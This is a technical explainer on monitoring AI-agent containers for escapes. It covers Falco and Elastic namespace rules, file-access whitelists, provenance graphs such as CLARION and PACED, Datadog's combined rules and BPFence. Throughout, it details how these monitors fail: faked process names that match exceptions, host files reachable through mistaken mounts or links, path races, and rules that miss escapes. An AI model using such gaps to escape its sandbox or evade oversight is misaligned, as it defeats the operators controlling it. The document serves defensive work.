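Elastic, a company that sells software for searching logs, publishes a rule that looks for the start of the unshare command. Falco's rule looks for the system call itself, so it doesn't depend on that command, but Elastic's rule misses programs that make the call directly. Elastic's software applies its rule to stored records, searching the last nine minutes of events every five minutes.

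The list of exceptions has grown since Elastic created the rule in August 2022. Counting each exempt program or pattern once gives these totals:

| Version of the rule | Exceptions | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| First version, for hosts | 4 | Two device-management programs (udevadm and systemd-udevd), unshare started by another unshare, and the package manager snap |
| Host version, as of December 2025 | 9 | The same four, with snap under an extra restriction, plus a Proxmox boot script, two locations of the remote-login server sshd, programs installed through snap, and the JetBrains Toolbox for programmers |
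| Container version, May 2026 | 14 | The same nine, plus a second pattern for Proxmox, a pair of command options, two programs that look for other operating systems on the disk, and a directory called /opt/SIGOS |

The first two rows are from Elastic's original text of the rule and Elastic's *Namespace Manipulation Using Unshare* (2022), and the third is from Elastic's *Namespace Manipulation Using Unshare in a Container* (2026). The container version had all 14 exceptions when Elastic created it. A container rarely has reason to run a Proxmox boot script or search the disk for other operating systems, so Elastic appears to have carried over exceptions that made sense on hosts. Each exception still applies to every container the rule covers.

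The totals also understate how much the exceptions allow. The JetBrains entry covers everything under one directory in any user's home, where that user can normally create files. The exception for the pair of command options applies to any program whose command line includes both.

Long lists are also easy to misread. The guide that accompanies the rule lists device managers, snap, Java applications and administrators' scripts as harmless callers of unshare, and it recommends excluding processes whose parent is named "java". But in the query that Elastic publishes with the guide, "java" only restricts the snap exception, so a parent with that name does not prevent an alarm and can even cancel the exemption that snap would otherwise have. Elastic notes that it produced the guide with generative AI and then reviewed it. Whether the guide or the query is wrong, an operator who relied on the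 guide would expect different alarms from the ones the rule raises.

A related Elastic rule, *Potential Privilege Escalation via unshare Followed by Root Process*, looks for unshare followed by a process running as root. It lists sandboxes, container tools and maintenance scripts as legitimate causes of this sequence, and recommends recording the approved tools and adjusting the rule by machine role, parent process or user account.

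### What a process name proves

Most of these exceptions depend on the name of a process or its parent. Linux normally takes the name from the file the process is running, and whoever creates the file chooses its name. A process can also change its own name while it runs, as runc's helpers do, so the name doesn't prove which program is running.

Process names are unreliable even when nobody intends to deceive. Falco warns that Java applications often have custom process names and recommends identifying them by their executable instead. Linux keeps only the first 15 characters of a name, so the lists in Falco's rules file contain entries such as "dpkg-preconfigu", with a comment that the missing letters are intentional. Such a list can't be used to distinguish programs whose names differ only after the fifteenth character.

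An AI agent could match an exception by accident. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in runc. The agent compiles runc and runs it inside its container to test the change, so the process is named "runc". The rule exempts any setns call this process makes, because the runc clause does not require the caller to be on the host. If the bug causes the process to join the wrong namespace, Falco raises no alarm under this rule.

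listendev's *Event* documents another monitor, which raises an alarm when runc's parent process is not a recognized container manager, because another program may be posing as the runtime. This check would detect the agent's test build as well as an impostor. But if it recognizes the parent by name, that name could be faked too.

Falco's developers have recognized that exceptions by name alone are too permissive. In an example about writing to program directories, they accept an exception that pairs a process with a directory but reject a process name alone as "too broad". They added structured exceptions to support such pairs, but according to a comment in the rules file, the rules there do not use them by default. The "Change thread namespace" rule still exempts several programs by name alone.

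The container a process runs in is better evidence than the process's name, because a contained program ordinarily can't choose its container. The container's image is also useful evidence, since the operator selects it. Falco can also detect whether an executable was part of the original image or was added later, at least with runtimes that use overlay filesystems. Any of these tests would make an exception harder to satisfy, whether accidentally or deliberately.

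### Local tuning

Falco's maintainers respond to complaints about noise by saying they never meant the published rules to be final. They describe the rules as something to modify or use as examples, and note that most users also write their own. In their style guide, they ask rule writers to include advice on tuning. This is reasonable because the maintainers can't know which network plugin or monitoring product a given operator uses. They have to choose between a list that covers many products and a rule that raises alarms on most users' machines.

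However, adding an exception is easier than removing one. Users can add their own through the rule's empty lists, but to remove a published exception they must replace part of the rule and check the replacement against later releases. Few operators run Calico, Cilium, Rancher, Weave Scope and Sysdig together, yet the published rule exempts parts of all five. False alarms also give operators a reason to add exceptions, but no alarm alerts them to an unnecessary one, so the list will tend to grow unless they deliberately review it.

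The whitelist can be much shorter for containers that run AI agents. The operator knows which host programs prepare the containers, and an agent that edits source code doesn't normally need to join another namespace. A local rule could therefore raise an alarm on any setns call from an agent's container, without exempting any program by name. If a few tasks do need the call, such as work on runc, the operator can exempt a single image reserved for them.

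Before relying on such a rule, the operator should test how Falco labels the runtime's own processes as they enter a container. In wgmax's event, the working directory was already in the container's filesystem, but Falco still reported the container as "host". If Falco switched to the container's label before runc finished calling setns, every command sent into the container would raise an alarm.

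The operator should also keep the local rule in a separate file. Falco's installer can update the published rule sets automatically, so a new exception in the incubating set can take effect on a machine before its operator has reviewed it.

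## How does a file-access whitelist reveal an escape?

With a file-access whitelist, the monitor refuses or reports access to any file that the operator has not listed. This catches a process that reads host files through a wrongly mounted directory, which a rule about setns can't detect because the process never changes namespace.

### Why opening a file is evidence

The kernel resolves every path from a contained process within the directory tree of the process's mount namespace. If the host's /home isn't mounted in that tree, no path in the container leads to it. So if a contained process opens a file that exists only on the host, either the container was set up with too much of the host mounted or the process has escaped. The monitor can raise an alarm without determining which happened.

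The monitor also has to distinguish the host's files from container files with the same name, such as /etc/shadow, which holds scrambled passwords. For each operation, the tracer in *Lic-Sec* therefore logs the file's mount point as well as the program and the file. For an operation inside a container, the mount point is in Docker's overlay filesystem. A file from an attached host directory should have a different mount point, even if its name looks ordinary.

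### A policy as a set of permitted triples

A file-access policy is a set P of triples (s, o, a), where s is a program, o is a file's path or label, and a is an operation such as read, write or execute. The rule is:

*Refuse or report an access (s, o, a) if it is not in P.*

In practice, one line of a policy stands for many triples. In *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers*, Lim, Stelea and colleagues give an example policy for a program called /usr/bin/foo. The policy lets foo read any file by default, read and write under /tmp, and load the system's shared libraries into memory. Foo's child processes inherit the same limits. This policy would stop foo from altering a host file, but not from reading the host's credentials, because the default permits all reads.

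A coding agent needs a stricter default. Suppose the operator writes these rules for every program in the agent's container:

| Path | Permitted operations |
|---|---|
| /work/app and everything below it | Read, write |
| /tmp and everything below it | Read, write |
| /usr/lib and everything below it | Read |
| Any other path | None |

The agent now works on its task, and the monitor checks five file events:

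| Event | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Python rewrites /work/app/login.py | Permitted | The agent is fixing the bug |
| The test program writes /tmp/results.xml | Permitted | It is saving its output |
| Python reads a library under /usr/lib | Permitted | Python needs it to run |
| Git reads /etc/gitconfig | Violation | Git is looking for its settings in the container's own files |
| The command cat reads /mnt/host/etc/shadow | Violation | Somebody attached the host's root directory at /mnt/host |

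The policy flags both of the last two events, although one is harmless and the other is an escape. Git looks for that settings file nearly every time it runs, so the false alarm will recur until the operator adds an exception. The narrowest exception is the triple (Git, /etc/gitconfig, read). Permitting the whole of /etc would also stop the false alarm, but would hide many more accesses.

The policy is also too strict to use as it stands. It grants no execute permission, so enforcing it would stop the agent from starting Python. The operator would have to permit reading and executing the programs in /usr/bin, and probably executing files in /work/app too, since a coding agent has to run what it compiles. Permitting execution in /work/app would also let the agent run anything it downloads into that project folder.

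### Four mechanisms that apply such policies

On Linux, AppArmor, SELinux, Landlock and eBPF programs can all apply these rules at LSM hooks. They differ in how they identify a file, who sets the policy, and whether they can report a violation without blocking the access.

| Mechanism | How a rule identifies a file | Who sets the policy | Can it refuse? | Can it only report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
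| AppArmor | Path | Administrator | Yes | Yes, in complain mode |
| SELinux | Label stored with the file | Administrator | Yes | Yes, in permissive mode |
| Landlock | File or folder that the process selects when it sets the limit | The process itself | Yes | No |
| eBPF at LSM hooks | Whatever the program's author chooses | Whoever may load the program | Yes | Yes |

AppArmor attaches a profile of permitted paths to a program. In enforcement mode, the kernel blocks anything outside the profile. In complain mode, it permits violations but logs them, as *Analysis of Docker Security* (2015) describes. Docker loads a default profile in enforcement mode on systems that support AppArmor. According to *Lic-Sec*, that profile forbids mounting and denies access to important host filesystems, but is otherwise permissive because it has to suit nearly every application. It doesn't list the files that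 a particular container needs.

**SELinux** labels each process and file, and permits operations based on the two labels. A policy might let processes with a container's label write only to files with a matching label, wherever those files are. Someone, usually a system administrator, has to assign the labels and write the rules. *Lic-Sec* mentions a proposal by Bacis and colleagues to package an SELinux policy with each container image, but the host's administrator would still have to enforce it.

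**Landlock** lets a process restrict itself and its future children without administrator privileges. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, use it to confine code that AI agents run on developers' machines. Their tool starts a child process and restricts it before it runs any untrusted code. The operator lists the readable paths and writable workspaces, and the design calls for blocking the rest of the home directory by default because it contains the developer's login keys. On their workstation, confinement added about 5 milliseconds to each start. The tool does not run on kernels older than Linux 6.12, which lack some of the limits it needs, instead of silently applying a weaker policy.

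When Landlock blocks an access, the program gets an error and may continue, but Landlock doesn't necessarily inform anyone. Linux 6.15 added audit records for Landlock's refusals, so on newer kernels a monitor can collect them as alarms. On older kernels, the operator needs another source of reports.

**eBPF programs at LSM hooks** can refuse an access, report it, or do both. Lim and colleagues built a version that applies each program only to one container's cgroup, so containers on the same host can have different policies, and each program adds almost no overhead to the other containers. Their system required kernel changes, but *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* describes support in Linux itself for attaching LSM programs to a cgroup.

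Where an eBPF policy attaches in the kernel determines whether it can block an operation or only report it. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) presents BPFence, a tool whose standard library covers 14 kinds of event. Thirteen use LSM hooks, so a policy can deny the operation or kill the process. The fourteenth, process creation through clone, uses a tracepoint (a fixed observation point in the kernel), so the library can only report it.

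Checking file accesses takes more time than checking namespace changes because programs open files constantly, and the kernel checks permission on each directory along a path as well as on the file. If each check takes time C and there are N directories, the checks for opening one file take at least C × (N + 1), so a file ten directories down needs 11 checks. Lim and colleagues point out that the directory checks are useful evidence, since a run of failures may mean that a program is scanning the filesystem for sensitive files.

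### Policies that change during a task

A fixed set of triples can't express a rule that depends on what the process did earlier. Wang and Zheng give the example of an agent that installs JavaScript packages and then runs tests. Only the installation needs to write to the node_modules folder. Their tool can detect when the test program starts and tighten the file rules for the rest of the run. They use the program's name only as a cue and leave the restriction to the kernel, because a hostile program can rename itself.

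BPFence has a policy template that lets a process use either of two groups of files but not both. Once the process has read from one group, the kernel blocks its access to the other. An operator could use this to stop an agent that has read one client's files from reading another's. The set of permitted triples then differs between processes and changes as each one runs.

### Writing a whitelist, or recording one

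An administrator can write a policy by hand, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes for SELinux on company machines. This requires knowing which files each program uses, including libraries, settings and temporary files that its users never see. Alternatively, the administrator can run the container for a training period, record what it does, and permit only that afterwards. AppArmor's complain mode can provide this record because it logs whatever the current profile would have refused.

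*Lic-Sec* tests this approach with two tools for Docker. Docker-sec, from 2018, records the capabilities and network connections a container uses between a "train-start" and a "train-stop" command, then writes an AppArmor profile that permits only those. Lic-Sec adds rules, based on an older tool, LiCShield, for files, mounts, links and the programs the container may execute.

The researchers began with 400 published exploits and kept the 42 that worked against containers with Docker's default protection. Of these, 33 attacked programs inside the container and nine attacked the kernel. They recorded profiles for the 20 most popular official images and ran the exploits on a host with a deliberately outdated kernel:

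| Target | Exploits that worked with Docker's defaults | With Docker-sec |
|---|---|---|
| Programs inside the container | 33 | 32 |
| Kernel, from 18 of the images | 9 | 0 |
| Kernel, from "Docker in Docker" and IBM DB2 | 9 | 9 |

Docker-sec gave the attacked programs little protection because most of the attacks used only access that the programs needed. Its protection against the kernel exploits depended on the container image. Docker in Docker (a container that runs other containers) and the database IBM DB2 used powerful capabilities during training, so Docker-sec permitted those capabilities, and the exploits used them too.

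Lic-Sec stopped eight of the nine kernel exploits in those two images by blocking the shell they needed. If no shell ran during training, Lic-Sec denied all use of /bin/bash, /bin/sh and /bin/dash. The eight exploits used only four kernel flaws, each once to gain privileges inside the container and once to escape. The result is therefore good evidence for forbidding shells in containers that don't use them, but weaker evidence for recorded file rules in general. An AI agent that works through a shell would use one during training, so Lic-Sec would not generate the rule against shells.

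### When the recording is incomplete

A recorded whitelist contains only the files that the container opened during the recording. If the program later needs another file, a monitor that enforces the whitelist breaks the program, and one that only reports violations raises a false alarm. The best data on this problem come from *The Cure is in the Cause* (Zhang, Leitner and colleagues, 2023), which studied how to shrink container images by deleting unused files. A deleted file affects a container much like a file it may not open, so the paper's tests also show how well a recorded whitelist would cover the files a program needs later.

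Researchers chose two to seven typical tasks for each of the 20 most downloaded application images in Docker's public registry. Two existing tools, Cimplifier and SlimToolKit, recorded which files each container used during those tasks and deleted all other files. Afterwards, only seven of Cimplifier's containers and eight of SlimToolKit's could repeat the same tasks. Both tools started tracing after the container was running, so they missed files it used during startup. They also missed some later accesses, such as those by a command that changes a file's owner.

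Zhang and colleagues then built the recording into the filesystem. Their system moves each file to a separate layer when a program first reads it, so it doesn't miss files read before a tracer starts, and all 20 containers passed. The image for the web server httpd shrank from 141 MB to 7 MB, and more than half of the images lost over 60% of their size. If httpd's recording had been used as a whitelist, reading most of the files in its own image would have raised an alarm.

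To test incomplete recordings, the researchers recorded only the most basic task for each container and then ran all of its tasks. Eighteen of the 20 containers still completed everything, because different tasks tend to need the same libraries. The publishing system Ghost failed at one of its five tasks because sitemap.xml was missing, and httpd could no longer list a directory. These results are promising for ordinary servers, but the researchers chose both the recorded tasks and the test tasks, and months of real use would include rarer ones. They recommend recording in production or limiting the method to containers with a well-defined job, which a general coding agent's container doesn't have.

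Kang, Marin and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, measured a similar gap for system calls and capabilities instead of files. For 15 popular images, their tool found 11% more system calls when they varied Docker's startup options and 22% more when they varied the workload. The additional calls came from common situations. For example, the database Redis makes extra calls when it saves data to disk, and fails with "Operation not permitted" if a policy blocks them. Testing ten setups for five minutes each takes 50 minutes per image, so Kang and colleagues do this before deployment. They leave out general-purpose images such as Ubuntu and Python because nobody can predict what users will run in them.

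A recording can also include files that the whitelist shouldn't allow. If the container is already compromised during training, the attacker's files go on the whitelist. If the operator has attached the wrong host directory and a program reads from it, the whitelist will allow that access. The operator therefore has to read the recorded list and remove entries that the job doesn't need. *AgentGuardian* (2026) learns policies from AI agents' recorded runs, but its rules restrict the inputs to an agent's tools, not the files that the kernel opens.

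### Lists of forbidden files

Many monitors take the opposite approach and list what a process must not access. They raise an alarm only for files on that list, so they miss access to a file the operator never considered. A whitelist would catch it, because it raises an alarm for everything not explicitly permitted. The forbidden list is much easier to run, since programs can use thousands of ordinary files without anyone having to list them.

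Three of the rules that Falco loads by default illustrate the difference:

| Rule | What raises an alarm | Type of list |
|---|---|---|
| Read sensitive file untrusted | A program that is not exempt opens a listed password or login file for reading | Forbidden files, with exempt programs |
| Detect release_agent File Container Escapes | A sufficiently privileged contained process opens a file for writing whose name ends in "release_agent" | One forbidden file |
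| Drop and execute new binary in container | A contained process runs a program that was not part of the container's image | Whitelist of the image's own programs |

Falco's default rule "Read sensitive file untrusted" covers a short list of forbidden files, but many programs have good reasons to read them. Its condition has 17 entries for exempt program names, most of which are themselves lists, and 15 other named exceptions. The exempt programs include shells and package managers. A forbidden list can therefore need nearly as much maintenance as a whitelist if ordinary software uses the forbidden files. A companion rule catches some of the reads that these exemptions let through. It raises an alarm if a trusted program reads a sensitive file some time after startup, because such programs normally need these files only when they start.

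For the coding agent, the rule would avoid a false alarm when Git reads its settings, but it would probably also miss the escape. Falco's list contains locations such as those under /etc, while the host's password file appeared in the container as /mnt/host/etc/shadow. A sample policy in *eBPF-PATROL* (2025) has the same weakness if it matches paths exactly. It denies every container access to /etc/shadow, which protects the container's own copy but leaves the host's copy readable at the longer path.

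The release_agent rule avoids this problem by testing only the end of the path, so it works wherever the file appears in the container. The file belongs to an older version of the cgroup system and names a program that the kernel will run on the host, so a contained process should not write to it. The rule also requires the process to have CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and either to be root or to have a capability that overrides file permissions. These conditions reduce false alarms but exclude attempts by processes without the privileges to succeed, so an operator who wants to detect those attempts needs a broader rule.

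Falco's rule "Drop and execute new binary in container" comes closest to the whitelist for the coding agent. It permits only the programs in the original image, so the operator doesn't have to write the list. The rule is useful for servers because attackers often bring a new program into a container and run it, but a coding agent does the same whenever it compiles and tests a program. The operator can exempt an image, but that turns the rule off for everything in its containers. The rule also doesn't detect new scripts, because the program being executed is an interpreter such as Python, which is already in the image.

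### One file with several names

Rules based on paths assume that a path identifies a file, but a file can have several paths, and the same path can lead to different files.

A symbolic link is a small file that points to another path. If a monitor checks only the requested path, a link in the project folder can make a sensitive file look like part of the project. A hard link is a second directory entry for the same file, and neither entry is the primary one. Attaching a directory in a second place also gives everything inside it a new path, as happened with the host's password file. Falco has rules that raise an alarm when a process creates a symbolic or hard link to a sensitive file, and AppArmor has a separate permission for creating hard links. Both apply when the new path is created, because a later rule might not recognize it.

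A permitted path can also come to refer to different files. If a process moves into the host's mount namespace, /tmp becomes the host's /tmp, and the agent's path rules still permit writing there. If somebody mounts a host directory below /work/app, the project rule covers everything in it.

A path can change, or come to refer to a different file, between the monitor's check and the kernel's use of it. When a process calls open, it passes the address of the path's text in its own memory. A monitor at the entry to the call can read and approve that text, but the kernel then reads it again, and another thread may have changed it. Between the two readings, someone could also replace a folder on the path with a link. This is less of a problem for the setns monitors described earlier, because setns takes plain numbers as arguments. A program on the host that follows a path under a container's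 control can be misled in the same way.

LSM hooks avoid this race because the kernel has already found the file when it calls the hook, so the check applies to the file it is about to open. A monitor that only raises alarms can still use eBPF programs attached through kprobes to detect careless or accidental access, so Lim and colleagues are too strict when they call such programs useful for measuring performance but not appropriate for building security tools. But an enforcing policy should not depend on a path copied at the entry to a system call. Wang and Zheng follow this principle in their tool, where a supervisor outside the kernel makes decisions that depend on a program's behavior. They leave path strings out of the events the supervisor inspects and put all path rules in Landlock.

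### Identifying the file itself

A whitelist can avoid ambiguous names by tying its rules to something that stays with the file, such as an SELinux label. The file keeps its label if somebody renames it, links to it or mounts its directory elsewhere. If a policy lets the agent write only to files with its container's label, a process that reached the host's /tmp would get an error when it tried to write there, regardless of the path, because the host's /tmp has a different label.

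A monitor can also identify a file by the kernel's own object for it. Lim and colleagues warn that an inode number is not enough, because files on different filesystems can have the same number. The monitor also needs the filesystem's identifier. As with its namespace records, it must delete entries for files that no longer exist. An eBPF program can avoid this bookkeeping by storing its data with the kernel object, so that the kernel removes both together. However, this data lasts only while the kernel keeps the object in memory, whereas SELinux stores its labels on disk.

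Neither method suits every file. Many editors save a document by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one. The path stays the same but the inode number changes, so a whitelist of individual inodes would raise an alarm each time the agent saved its work. A copied file may also get the label of its new folder, even if it contains the same secret. A rule about the folder works better for project folders, where files are often created and deleted. Landlock ties a rule to the folder itself when the process sets the limit, then allows access to everything beneath it. The rule still applies if the folder is renamed, and new files need no entries of their own.

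An operator could use folder rules for the agent's project and temporary files, and labels for everything that belongs to the host. The list of folders that the container may share with the host should come from the job description, because a list copied from a running container will include any directory that somebody mounted by mistake.

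## Does combining the two signals make detection more reliable?

Raising an alarm only when both signals appear produces fewer false alarms but misses more escapes, while raising one at either signal does the reverse. To reduce both kinds of error, a monitor has to use the connection between events, such as whether the process that changed namespace also started the process that read a host file.

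### Why one event rarely settles the matter

The nsenter call in Tetragon's sample may have targeted namespaces the process was already in, and Git's read of /etc/gitconfig violated the file policy but did no harm. Vendors differ on how much weight to give a single event of this kind. Elastic's *Nsenter Execution with Target Flag Inside Container* rates a single matching command "high" severity. Splunk's *Cisco Isovalent*, a rule for possible escapes to the host, creates only a "risk event", which does not by itself become a finding for the security team.

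Suppose a namespace rule raises an alarm in 5% of harmless tasks and 90% of escapes, and a file rule does so in 10% and 80%. If the two rules err independently, the combinations work out as follows:

| Alarm condition | Harmless tasks with an alarm | Escapes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Namespace change | 5% | 90% |
| File violation | 10% | 80% |
| Both | 0.5% | 72% |
| Either | 14.5% | 98% |

Over 10,000 harmless tasks, these rates would produce 50 false alarms if the monitor requires both signals and 1,450 if it accepts either. The rates are invented, and the calculation assumes the signals are independent, which real signals are not. For example, an agent testing a build of runc could set off both rules in one harmless task. A monitor that requires both signals will also miss every escape through a wrongly mounted directory, since the process never changes namespace.

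The monitor also has to group related events. Two alarms from one container an hour apart may be unrelated. A provenance graph helps because it records which process started which, and which files each one touched. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its edges are events such as "fork", "read" and "write". An investigator can follow the edges from a suspicious event back to its cause and forward to its consequences.

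### How namespaces confuse the graph

Many provenance tools build their graphs from Linux Audit, the kernel's log of system calls. *CLARION* (Chen, Irshad and colleagues, 2021) showed that containers corrupt these graphs because the log mixes the host's names with the container's.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a shell inside a container has process number 2976 on the host. It starts a child, and the kernel returns 10, the child's process number inside the container, which Linux Audit logs. When the child then runs the command cat, Linux Audit logs it under its host number, 3030. A tool that doesn't link the two numbers to the same process creates two nodes, so the graph loses the connection between the shell and what its child did. Chen and colleagues call this fragmentation.

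The child process reads /etc/passwd in the container, and a process on the host reads the host's own /etc/passwd. The same path appears in the log for both, so the tool draws one file with two readers. This ambiguity is particularly bad for detecting escapes, because a contained process reading the container's file looks exactly like one reading the host's.

CLARION, which extends an open-source provenance tool called SPADE, has a separate fix for each type of namespace that causes trouble:

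| Namespace | Error in the graph | CLARION's fix |
|---|---|---|
| PID | One process becomes two nodes | A kernel module converts the child's number to its host number; the graph keeps both |
| Mount | Two files become one node | CLARION adds the container's directory on the host to the start of each path |
| Network | Two connections become one node, or a connection loses its other end | Kernel modules record how the host translates addresses and ports |
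| IPC | Two message queues become one node | CLARION labels each queue with its namespace, since it has no host name |

The mount fix requires no kernel changes. A runtime normally moves into the container's directory and then makes that directory the root of the file tree. CLARION records each process's last working directory. When the process changes its root, CLARION stores that directory as a prefix, adds it to every path the process uses afterwards, and copies it to the process's children. The container's password file then appears under a path beginning /var/lib/docker, while the host's remains /etc/passwd.

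CLARION also labels every process with its PID, mount, network and IPC namespaces, plus the PID namespace its future children will enter. It updates these labels at each clone, unshare and setns call, so the graph records namespace changes as well as file accesses.

CLARION identifies a container's boundary by grouping the processes that share a PID namespace. This grouping would not separate a container from the host if an operator gave the container the host's PID namespace. Splunk recommends monitoring that setting closely because it increases the risk of escape. The setting also means that Chen and colleagues go too far when they justify the grouping by stating that container runtimes never let containers share a PID namespace.

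CLARION's handling of container startup is more widely useful. Startup begins when a process creates new namespaces and ends when a descendant executes the container's application. CLARION finds this pattern and marks that part of the graph. A monitor that recognizes the whole startup sequence has more evidence than Falco's namespace rule, which has to exempt runtimes by name even though any program can adopt such a name.

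### What the CLARION tests measured

Chen and colleagues reproduced three published Docker escapes and compared SPADE's graphs with CLARION's.

In the first escape, a container overwrites the host's runc program. SPADE's graph was split into disconnected pieces, and it merged a library in the container with the host's library of the same name. CLARION's graph connected the steps and showed that runc had loaded a library from inside the container, which it should never do. In the second escape, SPADE's graph wrongly implied that the attack had altered a library on the host, when it had altered the container's copy. The third escape depends on a race condition during file copying. The two graphs were nearly identical, although only CLARION's marked the malicious process as running in a container.

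The researchers also ran ordinary software and counted two common kinds of error, in process creation and in file access. These are their figures for the web server nginx:

| Setup | Wrong edges in SPADE's graph | Separate pieces, SPADE | Separate pieces, CLARION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker, one container | 1,558 | 26 | 21 |
| Docker, four containers | 7,492 | 49 | 31 |
| rkt (another container engine), one container | 10,671 | 34 | 28 |
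| rkt, four containers | 65,022 | 66 | 36 |

The damage grows with the number of containers, which matters to anyone running hundreds of agents on one machine. For some single containers, such as one running the Redis database under Docker, both tools produced the same number of pieces.

These tests show that the graphs are more accurate, but they do not give a detection rate, because CLARION does not raise alarms. An analyst still has to recognize the escape in the graph.

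Ten small services took 0.4% to 4.2% longer to start with CLARION than with SPADE alone. The full system added 3% to 15% compared with no auditing. Chen and colleagues attribute most of this overhead to Linux Audit, but it accounted for only 31 of the 139 extra seconds in the worst case, an email service. With CLARION, the services produced 182 GB of logs in 24 hours, 4% more than with SPADE alone.

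### PACED and flows toward privilege

*PACED* (Abbas, Khan and colleagues, 2022), which shares three authors with CLARION, turned the provenance graph into a real-time detector. It looks for cross-namespace events, broadly operations that link a process in one namespace with something in another. Since many such events are legitimate, PACED applies a rule, privileged_flow, concerning reads and writes that go from a less privileged namespace to a more privileged one.

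A simplified rule of this type would be:

*Raise an alarm when a process reads or writes an object that belongs to a more privileged namespace than the process does.*

Here are two flows, with the owner of each node in brackets:

```
Benign:
dockerd [host] --writes--> settings.toml [container] --read by--> Python [container]

Malicious:
Python [container] --writes--> runc program [host] --executed by--> containerd-shim [host]
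```

In the benign flow, Docker's service on the host copies a settings file into the container. This crosses the boundary, but the rule permits it because the host is the more privileged side. Python then reads a file that belongs to its own container. In the malicious flow, a contained process writes to a program that belongs to the host, and the simplified rule raises an alarm at that write. The write is dangerous because, in the next edge, a host process runs the altered program with the host's privileges.

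The rule needs neither a list of trusted program names nor a setns call, but it depends on correct labels. If the graph merged the two copies of /etc/passwd, a harmless read in the container would look like a read from the host. The rule also raises a false alarm if the operator has deliberately shared a host folder with the agent and no whitelist covers that folder.

Abbas and colleagues tested PACED on Docker and Kubernetes with recent escape exploits, bad container configurations and benchmark programs. They report that PACED detected every escape in the test and had near-perfect accuracy overall.

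Baviskar and colleagues describe the same result as near-perfect *precision*, which is a different and stronger claim. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, and precision is the share of alarms that are real. Suppose a monitor judges 10,000 tasks, ten of which are escapes, and detects all ten but also raises 100 false alarms. Its accuracy is 99%, but its precision is only 9%, because 100 of its 110 alarms are false. An operator who answers the alarms needs to know the precision, measured on work like their own.

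### How far known exploits predict unknown ones

A detector that misses no exploits in a test may still miss some later. For example, if it catches all of 20 exploits chosen at random, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The larger problem is that nobody can choose future exploits at random. Researchers test published exploits, which they may have studied while designing the rule.

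A rule like privileged_flow may still catch some new exploits because, like Jian and Chen's namespace check, it checks for the effect of an escape, regardless of which flaw caused it. If an exploit alters a host file through kernel memory, the monitor won't record the write, but it might record what the altered program does later.

The most informative test would be to freeze the rule and then try it on exploits disclosed afterwards. PACED's code and data are public, so other researchers can run that test.

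### Adding the file whitelist to the graph

A monitor can use one graph both to identify container processes and to apply a file-access whitelist. For Docker, the monitor can start from containerd-shim, the host process that manages a single container. It labels that process with the container's ID and the container's directory on the host, and every descendant process inherits the label.

When a labeled process accesses a file, the monitor appends the logged path to the container's directory path and compares inode number and filesystem to see whether the same file exists there. If it does not, the process has accessed something outside the container's tree, and the monitor checks the whitelist.

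The whitelist has to include /proc, /sys and /dev, along with files such as /etc/hosts and /etc/resolv.conf, because the runtime mounts these separately. It also needs the agent's project folder if that folder is on the host. The monitor can automatically accept the libraries and settings files in the image, so this whitelist is much shorter than one that lists them all.

The graph is most useful after an alarm, because the same file access should get a different response depending on how the file became reachable. Suppose `cat` has read the host's password file at `/mnt/host/etc/shadow`. The investigator can follow the edges backward to see whether the runtime mounted the host's directory during startup or a process in the container mounted it later. In the first case, an operator made a mistake, and the agent may have come across the file while searching for something else. In the second,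 something in the container deliberately changed what it could reach.

### Datadog's combinations

Commercial monitors often use a simpler method, which is to sort events into groups and look for groups that occur together. Datadog's *Container escape attack*, a rule from a monitoring company, does this within a single "execution context". All nine of its cases require a group called enumeration, in which a process reads files such as /proc/*/cgroup and /proc/*/mountinfo that describe the container's surroundings. The rest of each condition determines the severity:

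| Severity | Required in addition to enumeration |
|---|---|
| Critical | Changing the runc program, or using a file descriptor that runc has leaked |
| Critical | Loading a kernel module |
| Critical | Writing to the kernel's core_pattern setting |
| Critical | Tracing or altering a host process with ptrace, a debugging call |
| Critical | A privileged container, and a write to release_agent |
| High | A privileged container, and namespace manipulation |
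| High | A search for container-management sockets, and use of management tools |
| Medium | Namespace manipulation, and evasive execution (such as running a hidden file) |
| Medium | Use of management tools, and evasive execution |

Datadog's rule never raises an alarm for namespace manipulation alone. This group includes using nsenter or unshare to escape and mounting the host's filesystems. The command that Elastic rates as high severity would trigger Datadog's rule only if activity from at least two other groups also occurred.

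The "privileged container" condition overlaps with the namespace signal, because a process normally needs CAP_SYS_ADMIN to enter the host's mount namespace, and Datadog defines a privileged container as one that starts with that capability. Requiring a privileged container usefully filters out attempts that would have failed anyway, but the condition is not met if a contained process gains the capability later through a kernel flaw.

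Requiring enumeration is more doubtful. An intruder who already knows how the container is set up doesn't need to look around. Datadog also counts these reads only if the program came from the container's upper layer, which holds files added or changed since the container started, so it would not count an agent reading the same information with the image's own copy of cat. It could, however, count reads by a Java runtime that the agent has just installed, which may read those files at startup to find out how much memory it can use.

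None of the nine cases covers a contained process that reads a host file through a directory the operator mounted by mistake. The rule combines the namespace signal with a few particularly dangerous file operations, so it does not replace a file whitelist.

Datadog's first instruction after an alarm is to assume that the host is compromised and isolate it immediately. On a machine with 200 agent containers, a false alarm would then interrupt 200 tasks. This is a good reason to require several kinds of evidence before isolating a host, but not before notifying someone.

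### Alerting against refusing

BPFence, described earlier for its file policies, checks combinations of events in the kernel so that it can block the last step of a sequence. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* criticizes Falco because its rules evaluate single events and can only raise alarms. Tetragon can block an operation, but its filters check only the current event.

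The criticism of Falco is slightly overstated, because Falco's rules can refer to a process's parents and to how long it has been running, which depend on earlier events. But unlike a Falco rule, a BPFence policy can say that an operation should be refused if the same process performed another specific operation earlier.

In one example, BPFence watches for a process that reads a private login key, connects to another machine on port 22, the usual port for remote logins, and then executes a program. It stores two flags:

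1. When the process reads a key, BPFence sets *key_read*.
2. When the process connects on port 22, BPFence sets *ssh_connected*, but only if *key_read* is already set.
3. When the process tries to execute a program, BPFence kills it if *ssh_connected* is set.

In logical form, the policy is

*G ¬(ssh_connected ∧ exec)*

where G means "at every point in the run" and ¬ means "not". Each of the three steps is ordinary. The policy forbids only the complete sequence.

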